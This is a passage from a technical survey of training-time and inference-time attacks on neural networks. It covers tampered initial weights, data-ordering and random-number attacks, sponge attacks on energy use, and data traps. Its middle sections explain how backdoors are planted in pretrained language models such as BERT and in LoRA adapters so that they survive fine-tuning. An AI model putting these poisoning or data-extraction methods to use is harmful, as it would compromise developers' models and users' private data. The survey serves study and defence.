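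Some untampered networks in *Adversarial Initialization* reached only 60% or 80% accuracy on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, so a developer can't tell from one poor result whether the cause is an attack or bad luck. If training with a few other seeds also gave poor results, bad luck would be less plausible, because the tampered library rearranges the weights every time.

### What developers advise each other to check

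The loss still falls during the attack, but more slowly and less far. A developer working on a new task doesn't know how low the loss should get, so the curve may not look suspicious.

To see what such a developer might try next, Grosse and colleagues searched two question-and-answer sites for programmers in November 2019 and January 2020. They looked at 332 posts about poorly performing neural networks and excluded any that were unanswered, duplicated or off-topic. In 115 of the remaining questions, accuracy was low on both training and test data, as it is under the attack. Replies pointed to a bug in 32.2% of these cases, concerned the data in 31.3% and suggested another model in 30.4%.

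Only four of the 115 questions (3.5%) drew advice that could have exposed the attack. In three of them, the network seemed not to be learning at all or the loss was growing out of control, symptoms an attacker would try to avoid. The fourth reply recommended checking the gradients for errors, but this might not reveal the attack because the gradients are mathematically correct.

More developers may know the right check than the low count suggests. One of the four replies recommends looking for layers whose outputs are all zero or all nonzero. It scored 167 on the site, while the others scored 0 or 1, so many more people probably read it. The study also didn't have anyone repair a tampered network, so it shows what advice was available but not how long a developer would take to find the cause.

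### Starting weights that lead to overfitting

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, constructed a different kind of harmful starting weights. They were studying why large networks generalize so well (give correct answers on new data), not attacks. Many researchers credited stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual batch-by-batch form of gradient descent, with steering networks toward simple solutions.

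To test this, they made several copies of every training image, blanked out random pixels in each copy and gave it a random label. They trained a network until it had memorized these labels, then used its weights as the starting point for ordinary training on the correct labels. An attacker would need the training images to construct these starting weights, but not their true labels. This is more knowledge than an attacker would need to rearrange random weights.

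Networks started from these weights still learned to classify nearly all training images correctly, and about as fast as networks started from random weights. Their accuracy on new images was much lower, by up to 40 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. These results are the "bad global minima" in the paper's title, where the training loss is as low as it can get but the network generalizes badly.

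Standard training techniques largely removed the damage. Data augmentation trains the network on randomly cropped and mirrored images, L2 regularization penalizes large weights, and momentum carries part of each step over into the next. The table gives average test accuracies over five runs for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | From random weights | From the bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
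| With augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With L2 regularization | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation and L2 regularization | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Liu and colleagues say that no single technique restores the accuracy reached by training from random weights. But momentum alone came within 0.2 percentage points of that accuracy, which is about as much as the results varied between runs.

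They also measured how far training moved the weights, as a multiple of the size of the final weights:

d = ‖W_start − W_end‖ / ‖W_end‖

Plain SGD moved ResNet18 only 0.2 from the bad start, just enough to fit the correct labels, compared with almost 1 from a random start. With all three techniques, the distance from the bad start was 12.4. This is possible only if the starting weights were at least 11 times as large as the final ones, so the penalty on large weights probably played a large part by shrinking the weights that encoded the memorized labels.

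Later studies reproduced the effect on a small scale. In *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024), two-layer networks for MNIST did worse on new digits the longer they had first trained on random labels. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) tested another way to recover from bad initial weights. It started from weights that fit the training data perfectly but reached only 48% accuracy on test images. Plain SGD would leave these weights unchanged because the gradient is zero, but adding random noise to the labels during training brought the network to within one percentage point of its normal accuracy.

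A developer could easily fix this kind of bad initialization without suspecting an attack. In the forum study, 21 questions described the high training accuracy and low test accuracy that it causes. For 71.4% of these, someone suggested changing the data, such as by collecting more, and for 43% someone recommended regularization or similar methods. Ordinary training recipes for image networks already include these techniques. Silenced neurons are harder to fix this way because they get no gradient from the data, so momentum, for example, has no such gradient to accumulate.

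### Checking and replacing the initial weights

The sorted weights are easy to detect from the averages of single rows. In a normally initialized layer with 784 inputs, the average of a row typically lies within σ/28 of zero. After an even split, half of the rows average −0.80σ and the others 0.80σ, which is 22 standard deviations from the average expected by chance. Even soft knockout with r = 0.2 shifts every row average by nearly 10 standard deviations or more. A program can compute these averages in one pass over the weights. Grosse and colleagues show that plotting the matrix also reveals the attack, because the rearranged weights form visible blocks instead of looking like noise.

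Developers can remove the attack without detecting it, either by redrawing the initial weights with trusted code or by shuffling them. They can also test a library on a task with a well-known result, such as MNIST, and investigate if the accuracy is too low. An attacker could evade this test by not targeting networks of the size usually used for MNIST. Convex models are immune to the attack, but they are rarely a good option for tasks like image recognition.

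In the doctoral thesis *Why is Machine Learning Security so hard?*, which includes this work, Grosse (2020) describes the attack as straightforward to defeat once the user knows about it, unlike evasion and most other attacks.

The harder problem is that the attack assumes access to the code that sets the initial weights. Someone with that access can often change the rest of the training code too, and a check inside the same library would be worthless. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes an attack from within the training code that disturbs learning too late for the network to recover. The victim pays for the full training run, gets a worse model and may blame unlucky initialization. Checking the initial weights wouldn't reveal this attack. An attacker who rearranges the initial weights instead has the advantage that the tampered code finishes running before training starts.

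### Later uses of silenced neurons

*When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2021) describes a different use of silenced neurons, which is to extract private data in federated learning, where users train a shared model on their own devices and send only gradients to a central server. The gradient for a neuron's weights is a sum of the inputs that activate the neuron, each multiplied by a factor. If only one input in a batch activates the neuron, the gradient is a multiple of that input, and the server can read the input from it.

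A dishonest server sends out weights that keep most neurons inactive on most inputs. Boenisch and colleagues perfectly recovered more than half of the images in batches of 100 from ImageNet. The server doesn't need a tampered library, because it already sets the shared weights.

In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to cause a similar failure without altering the victim's random initial weights. They applied a version of soft knockout to their own copy of a network, then generated images whose gradients resembled those of the damaged copy. They added 200 of these images, all with the same label, to MNIST's 60,000 training images.

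After five epochs, the networks in eight of the ten versions of the attack (one per label) had accuracies of around 87%, compared with about 96% for clean training. The other two largely or fully recovered. So did a network trained on 2,000 artificial images covering all ten labels, so more poison didn't mean more damage. Li and colleagues ran each version only once, and longer training might have repaired more of the networks. A network that never recognized one of the ten digits would also lose about nine points, so the accuracy figures alone don't show that neurons died.

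No published study appears to have repeated the original rearrangement attack on networks with batch normalization or skip connections, which are both standard in modern image networks. Liu and colleagues tested ResNet18 and other residual networks, which have skip connections, but their bad starting weights work by memorization and don't depend on silent neurons.

Batch normalization and skip connections would probably weaken the rearrangement attack. Batch normalization usually comes before ReLU and shifts each neuron's sums so that they average zero over a batch. A neuron with only negative weights would then be active on some of the images instead of none. A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so data and gradients can bypass the inactive layers.

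## Tampering with seeds, batch order and pretrained starting weights

An attacker can spoil training from the outset by arranging the initial weights. They can also tamper with the order of the training examples, the random number generator, or the weights trained by someone else that most projects today rely on.

### Clean examples in a harmful order

Developers shuffle the training examples so that each batch is a fair sample of the data. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who controls only the order. The attacker's code could be in the storage system or in the software that loads the data. The code records the examples in the first epoch without interfering and trains a small network on them. After that, it uses this network's losses to decide which examples to deliver next.

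If the N batches of an epoch have gradients g₁ to g_N at the starting weights θ, the weights at the end of the epoch are approximately

θ − η · Σⱼ gⱼ + η² · Σⱼ Σ_{k<j} Hⱼ gₖ

where Hⱼ describes how the gradient of batch j changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same in any order, but the second is not.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 0. Half of the batches have the loss ½(w − 1)² and half have ½(w + 1)², and the learning rate is 0.1. If the two kinds alternate, w stays within 0.1 of 0, the value that minimizes the average loss. Fifty batches of the first kind in a row move w to 0.99, and fifty of the second kind then move it to −0.99.

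Shumailov and colleagues sorted the data by loss in several ways. Some attacks changed only the order of the batches. Others moved examples between batches so that each batch contained examples with similar losses. The table gives the test accuracies for batches of 32.

| Order | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Whole batches reordered | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
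| Examples moved between batches | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

The last row understates the damage from the attack because these networks did best in the first epoch, before the attack began. The image networks then fell to about the level of random guessing.

Most of the damage from reordering whole batches may come from the loss of data augmentation rather than from the order itself. In these runs, the attacker replayed the images recorded in the first epoch with the same random crops, so the network saw no new crops after that. Leaving out augmentation alone lowered ResNet18's accuracy by 8.6 points in the study of bad starting weights described earlier. When Shumailov and colleagues let the attacker record new batches and crops in every epoch, reordering lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.64 points at any batch size. Moving examples between batches still reduced the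 network's best accuracy to between 10.6% and 35.2%.

### Imitating a poisoned batch

Order can also plant a backdoor. Gradient descent uses only the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have similar averages. If a poisoned batch would produce the gradient (0.2, −0.4), two clean images with the gradients (0.6, −0.2) and (−0.2, −0.6) have the same effect. The attacker computes the gradient of a batch X̂ of triggered images with false labels, then looks for a batch X of clean, correctly labeled images that minimizes

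‖∇L(X̂) − ∇L(X)‖²

Shumailov and colleagues drew 300 random candidates and used the best one. The clean images can repeat, so the attacker controls which images the network receives as well as their order. The table shows the share of triggered CIFAR-10 images that received the target label.

| Attack | Batches of 32 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| Pattern over the whole image, white-box | 91.0% | 69.5% |
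| Pattern over the whole image, black-box | 56.3% | 68.1% |
| Lines across the top, white-box | 33.9% | 21.8% |
| Lines across the top, black-box | 17.6% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary poisoning with false labels | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. Results for the large pattern varied a lot between target classes, with standard deviations of 13 to 21 points. The lines barely worked for the black-box attacker.

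Clean batches usually can't match the attacker's target gradient exactly. The paper's proof that they can imitate any gradient requires the clean gradients to vary in every direction, but the gradients of 50,000 images span at most 50,000 dimensions, and the network in this experiment has millions of weights. The attacker can therefore only approximate the target roughly, which probably explains why ordinary poisoning works better.

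A developer could detect either kind of attack by storing a checksum for each example and comparing it with what the loading software delivers.

### Early and late batches

The team announced the work on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, using the example of a credit-scoring model whose training data represent the whole population, but whose training starts with ten rich men and ten poor women. "Initialisation bias" would then skew the model against women. The argument is that the first steps can determine which of many possible solutions a network settles into. Developers also often lower the learning rate over time, which makes early steps larger than later ones.

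The team offered the credit example only as an illustration, though, and didn't report measuring it. In the one-weight model above, the last batches matter most because each step reduces the influence of earlier ones by a tenth. That model has only one solution, so this result doesn't rule out a lasting effect from early batches in a deep network.

There is only weak experimental evidence that an attacker can lower a model's accuracy by choosing which examples it trains on first. Li and colleagues chose which 100 of MNIST's 60,000 training examples the model would see first, aiming to push the weights of one layer down as far as possible. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 95.9% for ordinary training. Each figure comes from one run, and choosing 50 examples did less harm than choosing 20, so much of the difference could be chance.

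Shumailov and colleagues got a longer-lasting effect by attacking later. They changed the data order only in the tenth epoch, and one ordering still left accuracy 3 points lower at epoch 100. For backdoors in language models, Souly and colleagues found that poisoned fine-tuning examples worked best when spread evenly through training. When the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero.

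### A tampered random number generator

Computers usually produce random numbers with a fixed calculation that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same initial weights and the same batch order, so someone who tampers with the calculation could in principle influence both.

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, attacked a different use of randomness. Randomized smoothing adds bell-curve noise to many copies of an input and counts the model's answers. From the counts, it certifies a radius within which no change to the input should alter the majority answer:

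R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the spread of the noise, p_A and p_B are the shares of the two most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, shares of 90% and 10% give a radius of 0.32. If tampered noise shifts the shares to 99% and 1%, the radius rises to 0.58, although the model is no more robust.

The attack changed single bits inside the random number generator so that the noise was lopsided or bunched together. In a test on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the strongest version more than doubled the certified radius for 18% of the images that could be compared, and in one case multiplied it by 81. The attack did not change the model or its training, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage the same tampering would do to a training run.

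The sample size determines whether the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard tests for random number generators catch the attack, though Dahiya and colleagues say the tests miss it. Three of the tests caught every version in samples of a million bits, but the two subtlest versions mostly passed in samples of 100,000 bits or fewer. The recommended minimum for these tests is 100 bits. Testing the finished noise for a bell-curve shape caught seven of eight versions.

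### A backdoor that survives fine-tuning

When a developer fine-tunes a downloaded model, the supplier has chosen the starting weights. But the supplier doesn't control the fine-tuning, which may erase a backdoor.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, plan for this. Let L_P be the loss on triggered examples and L_FT the loss that the victim will later minimize. The first fine-tuning step changes L_P by about

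−η · (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

If the gradients are (1, −2) and (1, 1), their product is −1, so a step with η = 0.1 raises L_P by 0.1 and weakens the backdoor. The attacker therefore penalizes negative products while planting it:

L_P(θ) + λ · max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ))

The attacker doesn't know the real L_FT, but can estimate it from a public dataset for a similar task.

Kurita and colleagues also used rare words as triggers. A word that never occurs in the fine-tuning data gets almost no gradient, like the unused weight w₃ in the spam filter. Before planting the backdoor, they replaced the numbers that represent each trigger word with the average of those for ten words typical of the target class, such as words of praise for film reviews.

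The experiments used BERT, a language model from 2018. The victim fine-tuned it on short film reviews, while the attacker had only reviews from another website. Ordinary poisoning achieved a 14.5% success rate after fine-tuning and lowered clean accuracy from 92.9% to 83.1%. The gradient penalty raised the success rate to 99.8%, with 92.7% clean accuracy. With two other sources of reviews, ordinary poisoning already succeeded every time, and the penalty mainly preserved clean accuracy.

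Spam detection was harder to attack. Even with the victim's own data and 30 trigger words per email, the full method succeeded only 57.8% of the time, possibly because the spam in this dataset is so obvious.

Raising the victim's learning rate by a factor of 2.5 reduced the attack's success rate on film reviews from 100% to 65%, but clean accuracy also fell by about two points. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports a more durable backdoor. In a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, its success rate was 100% after fine-tuning on the attacked task and then on mathematics and programming. Reversing the order of the two stages made no significant difference.

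A supplier can also put the backdoor into an adapter, a small set of added weights that people train and share separately from the main model. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes an attack that exploits how a language model encodes token positions. It reports that the attack also works with LoRA, the best-known adapter method, and, in a separate result, that 90 poisoned examples are enough. An adapter is easier to remove than a poisoned checkpoint because training it leaves the original weights unchanged. Deleting it restores the original model, unless someone has merged the two.

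Kurita and colleagues suggest comparing a download's checksum with the publisher's, which exposes altered copies but not a dishonest publisher. They also suggest inserting every word in the vocabulary into sample texts and looking for rare words that flip the model's answer unusually often. This exposed the triggers in tests on film reviews and toxic comments. The triggers stood out less in spam, where the attack was weaker, and the method can miss triggers of several words.

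### Starting weights that store private data

A supplier may care more about the victim's data than about the model's answers. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) build neurons, which they call data traps, that each capture one fine-tuning example and keep it until training ends.

The trap computes h = ReLU(w · x + b), and its bias is low enough that few inputs activate it. When an input x̂ does, one step of gradient descent changes the weights and the bias to

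w′ = w − η · g · x̂ and b′ = b − η · g

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to h. The attacker knows the original w and b, so dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x̂. With x̂ = (0.5, 1.0), g = 20 and η = 0.1, the weights change by (−1, −2) and the bias by −2, and the quotient is (0.5, 1.0) again.

Later examples must not overwrite the first one. After the step, the trap's sum for any new input x is lower by

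η · g · (x̂ · x + 1)

If the inputs are never negative and g is large and positive, the sum stays below zero, and ReLU keeps the neuron inactive for the rest of training. The attacker makes g large by connecting the trap to the output through a huge weight. An input that activates the trap then gets an essentially random answer, which is wrong with probability 1 − 1/C when there are C classes. A wrong answer makes g positive. If the answer is right, the trap stays open, and later inputs usually corrupt what it has stored.

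In a small CIFAR-10 network with 64 traps, most of the reconstructed images looked the same as the originals. With ten classes, the formula predicts at most about 58 successful traps. That is a tiny share of the 50,000 training images, but the leak would be serious if the images were medical scans.

Feng and Tramèr also recovered recognizable grayscale images from a vision transformer and nearly complete questions from BERT. These larger models were more fragile, and a trap that stayed open could ruin the whole model, so the results exclude fine-tuning runs in which that happened. The victim also had to fine-tune all the weights, because a trap in frozen weights, as with LoRA, couldn't record anything. The paper leaves possible attacks on adapters to future work.

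An attacker normally needs the finished weights to read the traps, but Feng and Tramèr recovered an image from a small network with fewer than 10,000 queries. A simpler trap reacts to one chosen example and reveals whether the victim trained on it. Another paper called *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) strengthens this kind of membership test for image and language models.

Differentially private training clips each example's gradient and adds noise, which limits how much the model can leak about any one example. Roughly, adding or removing one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number that sets the strength of the guarantee. Some developers accept an ε above 8, which allows a factor of more than about 3,000, because real attacks usually achieve much less than the guarantee permits. Feng and Tramèr's trap came close to the limit, so such a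 loose guarantee offers little protection against a malicious supplier of pretrained weights.

In federated learning, the server receives the gradients directly, so the neurons it uses to capture inputs don't need to stay inactive afterwards. Boenisch and colleagues designed "trap weights" that keep neurons inactive on most inputs by pairing negative weights with slightly smaller positive ones. In one test with 1,000 neurons and batches of 100 ImageNet images, the server recovered 45.7% of the images exactly, compared with 21.8% using ordinary random weights.

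### What fresh random weights remove

A developer who suspects a checkpoint can discard its weights and train the same network from random ones. This removes a poisoned starting point and any data traps, but requires repeating the pretraining. It doesn't help if the attacker has changed the network's architecture (its layers and how they connect).

In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues added a connection that carries the original image past the trained layers to a detector. The detector has no trainable weights, so training can't change it. It outputs roughly zero for ordinary images and very large values for images with the trigger, and those values overwhelm the later layers. The paper compares this design with two backdoors stored in weights.

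| Where the backdoor is | Accuracy as delivered, clean and triggered | After fine-tuning on other traffic signs | After retraining from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, through poisoned data | 81.2% and 10.1% | Fades slowly | Gone |
| Weights, edited directly | 77.0% and 19.6% | Gone after one epoch | Gone |
| Architecture | 80.2% and 10.0% | Remains | Remains |

The first column of results is for CIFAR-10, and the attacker picked the best of 50 networks for each method. For the last column, the victim retrained the networks on faces. After retraining, the architectural backdoor cut accuracy on triggered images to chance and modestly reduced accuracy on clean images.

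This attacker can cause errors but can't choose which wrong answer the model gives, because the later weights don't exist yet when the attacker designs the network. A targeted version would need connections that treat the classes differently. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a different danger, in which a malicious architecture can leak or manipulate other users' outputs when a server processes several users' requests in one batch.

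The direct connection also makes the backdoor easier to find. Bober-Irizar and colleagues report that if the path contains trainable weights and the detector sometimes fires by accident, training can cancel the detector's effect. Reviewers can therefore look for paths from the raw input to the output that bypass the trained layers. This is practical for a standard network but harder for one designed by automatic search, because its connections are already irregular.

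## Sponge attacks that raise the energy cost of a prediction

A sponge attack increases the energy or time a model needs for each prediction, usually without changing the prediction itself. Many of these attacks prevent a chip or network from skipping unnecessary computation.

### What skipping zeros saves

Chips that skip multiplications by zero can also store zeros in compressed form, which reduces traffic to and from memory. Researchers express the combined saving as an energy ratio:

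energy ratio = energy with zero-skipping / energy without it

Suppose a chip normally skips half of a layer's operations and every operation uses the same energy, so the ratio is 0.5. If an attack cuts the skipped share to 20%, the ratio rises to 0.8, and the layer does 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times as much work. If the attack removed every zero, the ratio would be 1 and the work would double. No input can raise it further, because the chip would already be doing every operation in the layer. In general, an attack can multiply the work by at most 1 divided by the normal ratio.

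Accelerators that skip operations involving zeros save less in practice than the number of zeros suggests, so an attacker can remove less of the savings. Cinà and colleagues describe a 2016 accelerator whose designers found that 44% of operations involved a zero. Skipping all of them could in theory raise throughput by a factor of 1.79, but the average increase was a factor of 1.37.

A sponge example can affect zeros only among the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes from the input. NVIDIA's A100 can run faster if two out of every four weights are zero, but a sponge example can't affect those zeros because they are part of the model and stay the same for every input.

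### Searching for expensive inputs

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first sponge attack, which searches for inputs that make a model use far more energy than other inputs of the same size. The paper considers a white-box attacker and two kinds of black-box attacker. An interactive attacker can send any number of queries and measure the time or energy each answer takes. A blind attacker can't measure anything and reuses inputs found on another model.

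Their main method is a genetic search, which starts with a pool of about 1,000 random inputs and repeats three steps:

1. Measure or estimate the cost of every input in the pool.
2. Keep the most expensive tenth.
3. Combine pairs of these into new inputs and change a few words or pixels at random.

For text, a new input takes its left part from one parent and its right part from the other. For images, a new input takes each pixel from one of the two parents at random. The white-box version estimates energy use from the operations inside the network, while the black-box version uses measured time or energy. Most searches on text leveled off within 100 rounds.

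The other method needs the weights and works only on images, because it changes the input in small continuous steps and text doesn't allow that. It uses a standard optimization program to maximize

Σ over layers of ‖a‖₂

where a is the list of a layer's activations and ‖a‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Larger activations tend to mean fewer zeros.

### Thirty times the energy on language models

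The table shows how much energy a graphics card used for random text and for white-box sponge examples, relative to natural text of the same length.

| Task | Characters | Random text | Sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 50 | 1.9× | 2.1× |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 50 | 1.9× | 2.2× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 13.5× | 26.6× |
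| Translating English to French | 15 | 2.7× | 4.3× |
| Translating English to German (2018 model) | 15 | 1.4× | 30.8× |
| Translating English to Russian | 15 | 2.8× | 26.4× |

Shumailov and colleagues proposed that the attack could raise energy use by making the model process more tokens or by reducing the number of zeros in its computations. On language models, the extra tokens account for nearly all of the increase. Under attack, the German translator used 30.8 times as much energy on the graphics card and 30.6 times as much on a simulated chip that skips zeros. If the loss of zeros had contributed much, the increase should have been clearly larger on the simulated chip.

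Sponge examples can increase the number of tokens in both the input and the output. A tokenizer has short codes for common words and splits unfamiliar ones into pieces. One 16-letter word in the paper takes four tokens when spelled correctly and seven with a single typo, and in the worst case every character becomes its own token. Even random text therefore uses more energy than natural text. A sponge example uses much more if it also makes a translation model write a long output. Energy use only doubled on the two grammar and inference tasks, which have no such output.

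The blind attacker was much less effective. Sponge examples found on one English-German translator raised GPU energy use by a factor of 41 on that model, but only by factors of 1.8 to 2.8 on three other translators.

### The translation service

To test a deployed system, Shumailov and colleagues ran the black-box search against Microsoft's Azure translation service with 50-character inputs, using only the response time. Natural text took 1 millisecond on average, but in each of four runs the search found inputs that took several seconds, up to a maximum of about 6 seconds. Some of the translations were thousands of characters long. The experiments took around 200,000 queries in total. The team reported the problem to Microsoft.

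The factor of 6,000 compares response times and probably overstates the increase in computation. One millisecond is very fast for a translation. On the researchers' own graphics card, natural sentences took between 53 and 253 milliseconds, though with different models. The researchers suspected that Azure was caching earlier requests, because slow inputs became fast when sent again. If caching also sped up the natural sentences, translating one without the cache would have taken longer than a millisecond. The researchers expected that energy use had also risen by a factor in the thousands, but they had no way to measure it.

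### Why images leave less room

An image classifier typically resizes every picture to the same dimensions and gives one answer, so an attacker can raise the energy only by reducing the number of zeros in the network's computation. Shumailov and colleagues report an increase of 1% to 3% over ordinary photos. In their table of simulated energy, the better of the two searches raised the energy by 2.1% to 3.6%, depending on the network, with one network above 3%.

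The energy ratio explains part of this. ResNet-18 has a ratio of 0.871 on ordinary photos, so even a perfect attack could raise its energy by only 15%. The best sponge examples increased the share of nonzero values after ReLU from 59.6% to 68.5%. The share across the whole network rose less, from 86.9% to 89.6%, because many values don't come directly from a ReLU and are rarely zero. That is a relative increase of 3%, and the energy rose by the same proportion.

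Random noise also has the opposite effect on images. It costs less than ordinary photos, whereas random text costs more than natural text.

Müller and Quiring, in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, found out why some images are more expensive. The sponge examples, and the photos that produced the fewest zeros, all had large areas of uniform color. A convolutional filter looks for a pattern such as an edge, and in a flat area it finds none, so its output is close to zero. Batch normalization then rescales the output before ReLU. With a stored average μ and standard deviation s, and a learned scale γ (assumed positive) and shift β, the result is positive if the filter's output exceeds

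θ = μ − β·s/γ

In common networks, θ is more often negative than positive. Suppose θ is −0.3 and an image's outputs average zero. If the image is flat and its outputs have a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly all of them exceed θ and stay nonzero after ReLU. If the image is detailed and the standard deviation is 2, only about 56% do.

An attacker who knows this doesn't need a search. Müller and Quiring drew every pixel from a narrow bell curve, which gives an almost uniform image. They also picked the 100 photos that produced the fewest zeros from a public collection. The table gives the share of nonzero values after ReLU.

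| Network | Ordinary photos | Genetic search | Gradient search | Best 100 photos | Nearly uniform images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 59.2% | 66.8% | 67.2% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.7% | 59.3% | 57.1% | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 55.1% | 55.5% | 58.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 51.1% | 58.1% | 57.6% | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 39.7% | 46.7% | 46.4% | 43.7% | 46.2% |
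| DenseNet-201 | 47.8% | 55.1% | 55.6% | 51.3% | 53.0% |

The nearly uniform images did about as well as the searches, but a filter could easily spot them, whereas the photos look ordinary. If energy rises with the nonzero share as it did in the original experiments, even the 71.0% for ResNet-18 would mean only about 4% more energy.

### Can others reproduce the results?

te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024), in *The SkipSponge Attack*, write that they failed to reproduce the original sponge examples and that the complete code isn't public. The 2021 version of the original paper says that its authors released the attack code, the examples and the simulator. te Lintelo and colleagues don't say which results they tried to reproduce or what they got instead.

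Müller and Quiring had more success reproducing the published results with their own versions of both image searches. Their nonzero shares differed from the published ones by an average of 3.8 percentage points for the genetic search and 2.3 for the gradient search. Their genetic search worked better than the original, which had failed as an attack on ResNet-50 because its images produced slightly more zeros than ordinary photos do.

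The two studies also report different nonzero shares for ordinary photos on ResNet-50, 57.2% in one and 51.7% in the other, a difference nearly as large as the effect of the attack. So the effect on images seems real, but its exact size depends on the setup. This check covers only images, not the much larger increases on language models.

### Networks that can stop early

Early-exit networks save work in a different way, by stopping at a side branch once they are confident enough. Suppose a network has three equal stages, with an exit after each of the first two. If 60% of images leave after the first stage and 30% after the second, the average image needs

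0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 stages

An attacker who keeps every image in the network to the end doubles this to 3.

*A Panda? No, It's a Sloth* (Hong et al., 2020) introduced DeepSloth, an attack that keeps a network with early exits from stopping early. It adds a change to the image that people can't see and that pushes the probabilities at each exit close to an even split, so no exit is confident enough to stop. With access to the weights and a separate change for each image, the attack removed all the savings from early exits. Hong and colleagues also made universal changes that work on many images, and changes that carry over to a network the attacker can't inspect. Adversarial training, the standard defense against evasion, adds altered images to the training data, but it was not effective against DeepSloth.

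This attack works without special chips because the later stages require computation on any hardware. The operator also knows in advance that the worst case is running the full network plus its side branches.

Object detectors also do a variable amount of work after the network has finished, when they compare the many overlapping boxes it proposes and remove duplicates. In the worst case, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of boxes, so 100 boxes need about 5,000 comparisons and 10,000 boxes need about 50 million. An attack called Phantom Sponges adds a pattern to the image that makes the detector propose a very large number of boxes. The Phantom Sponges paper also reports a failed earlier attempt to make the network itself use more energy with a single pattern for all images, in the style of the original sponge examples.

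### Networks that compute with pulses

A sponge attack can remove larger energy savings from a spiking network than from an ordinary image classifier. A neuron in a spiking network sends a pulse only after receiving enough input, and each pulse causes one operation for every outgoing connection. The network does almost no work when there are no pulses, so engineers consider such networks for battery-powered sensors that are always on.

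Raptis and Stratigopoulos, in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (July 2026), attacked three spiking networks that recognize digits, speech and hand gestures. The networks' inputs were streams of zeros and ones, like those from cameras that record only changes in brightness. The attack used gradients to choose which bits to change in each input. These changes raised the number of operations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, and the prediction stayed the same for at least 98% of the samples.

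The gesture network normally uses about 9 millijoules per prediction, and the largest increase in the study was 13.24 millijoules. A device that makes one prediction per second would use about 1,100 extra joules a day at that rate, roughly half of what a common coin cell holds. However, the attacker would have to alter the data between the sensor and the network and solve a new optimization problem for every input, which may take too long for a live stream.

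Raptis and Stratigopoulos consider a universal version more realistic. It uses a single mask, computed in about a minute, to flip the same bits in every input. A tampered sensor driver could apply the mask, or a fixed light source could have a similar effect. The number of operations rose by a factor of only 1.09 to 1.24, which corresponds to about 70 to 190 joules a day for the gesture network at the same rate.

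Both versions need the network's weights. The energy figures are estimates, calculated by multiplying the number of operations by 23.6 picojoules, the published energy use per operation on Intel's Loihi research chip.

### Training a model to waste energy

In sponge poisoning, the training-time attack by Cinà and colleagues, nobody has to send special inputs. The attacker minimizes

[sum of L(x, y) over all training examples] − λ · [sum of E(x) over the examples the attacker controls]

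The first term keeps the model accurate, as in the objective for a backdoor. E measures how many activations are nonzero, and the attacker chooses λ to set how much E counts relative to the first term.

An exact count of nonzero values is no use for gradient descent, because it jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else. Cinà and colleagues use a smooth version, which adds up the following over every activation φ in the network:

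φ² / (φ² + σ)

With σ = 0.0001, an activation of 0 counts as 0, one of 0.01 counts as 0.5, and one of 0.1 counts as 0.99. Raising an activation further gains the attacker almost nothing, so training spreads small positive values over many neurons.

The sum of squares from the original sponge examples can be higher when fewer activations are nonzero. For example, it is 9 for the activations (3, 0) but 2 for (1, 1). When Cinà and colleagues trained with it, energy use never rose by more than 1% and sometimes fell, and one face classifier's accuracy dropped from 77.1% to 18.9%.

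The smooth count worked much better. The table gives the results for an attacker who controls 15% of the training updates. The last column shows the energy ratio after an attempt to repair the model.

| Data and network | Energy ratio, clean | Energy ratio, poisoned | Energy increase | Accuracy, clean and poisoned | Energy ratio, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.749 | 0.922 | 1.23× | 92.3% and 90.9% | 0.770 |
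| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.689 | 0.894 | 1.30× | 88.0% and 87.9% | 0.713 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 0.767 | 0.967 | 1.26× | 94.7% and 92.9% | 0.858 |
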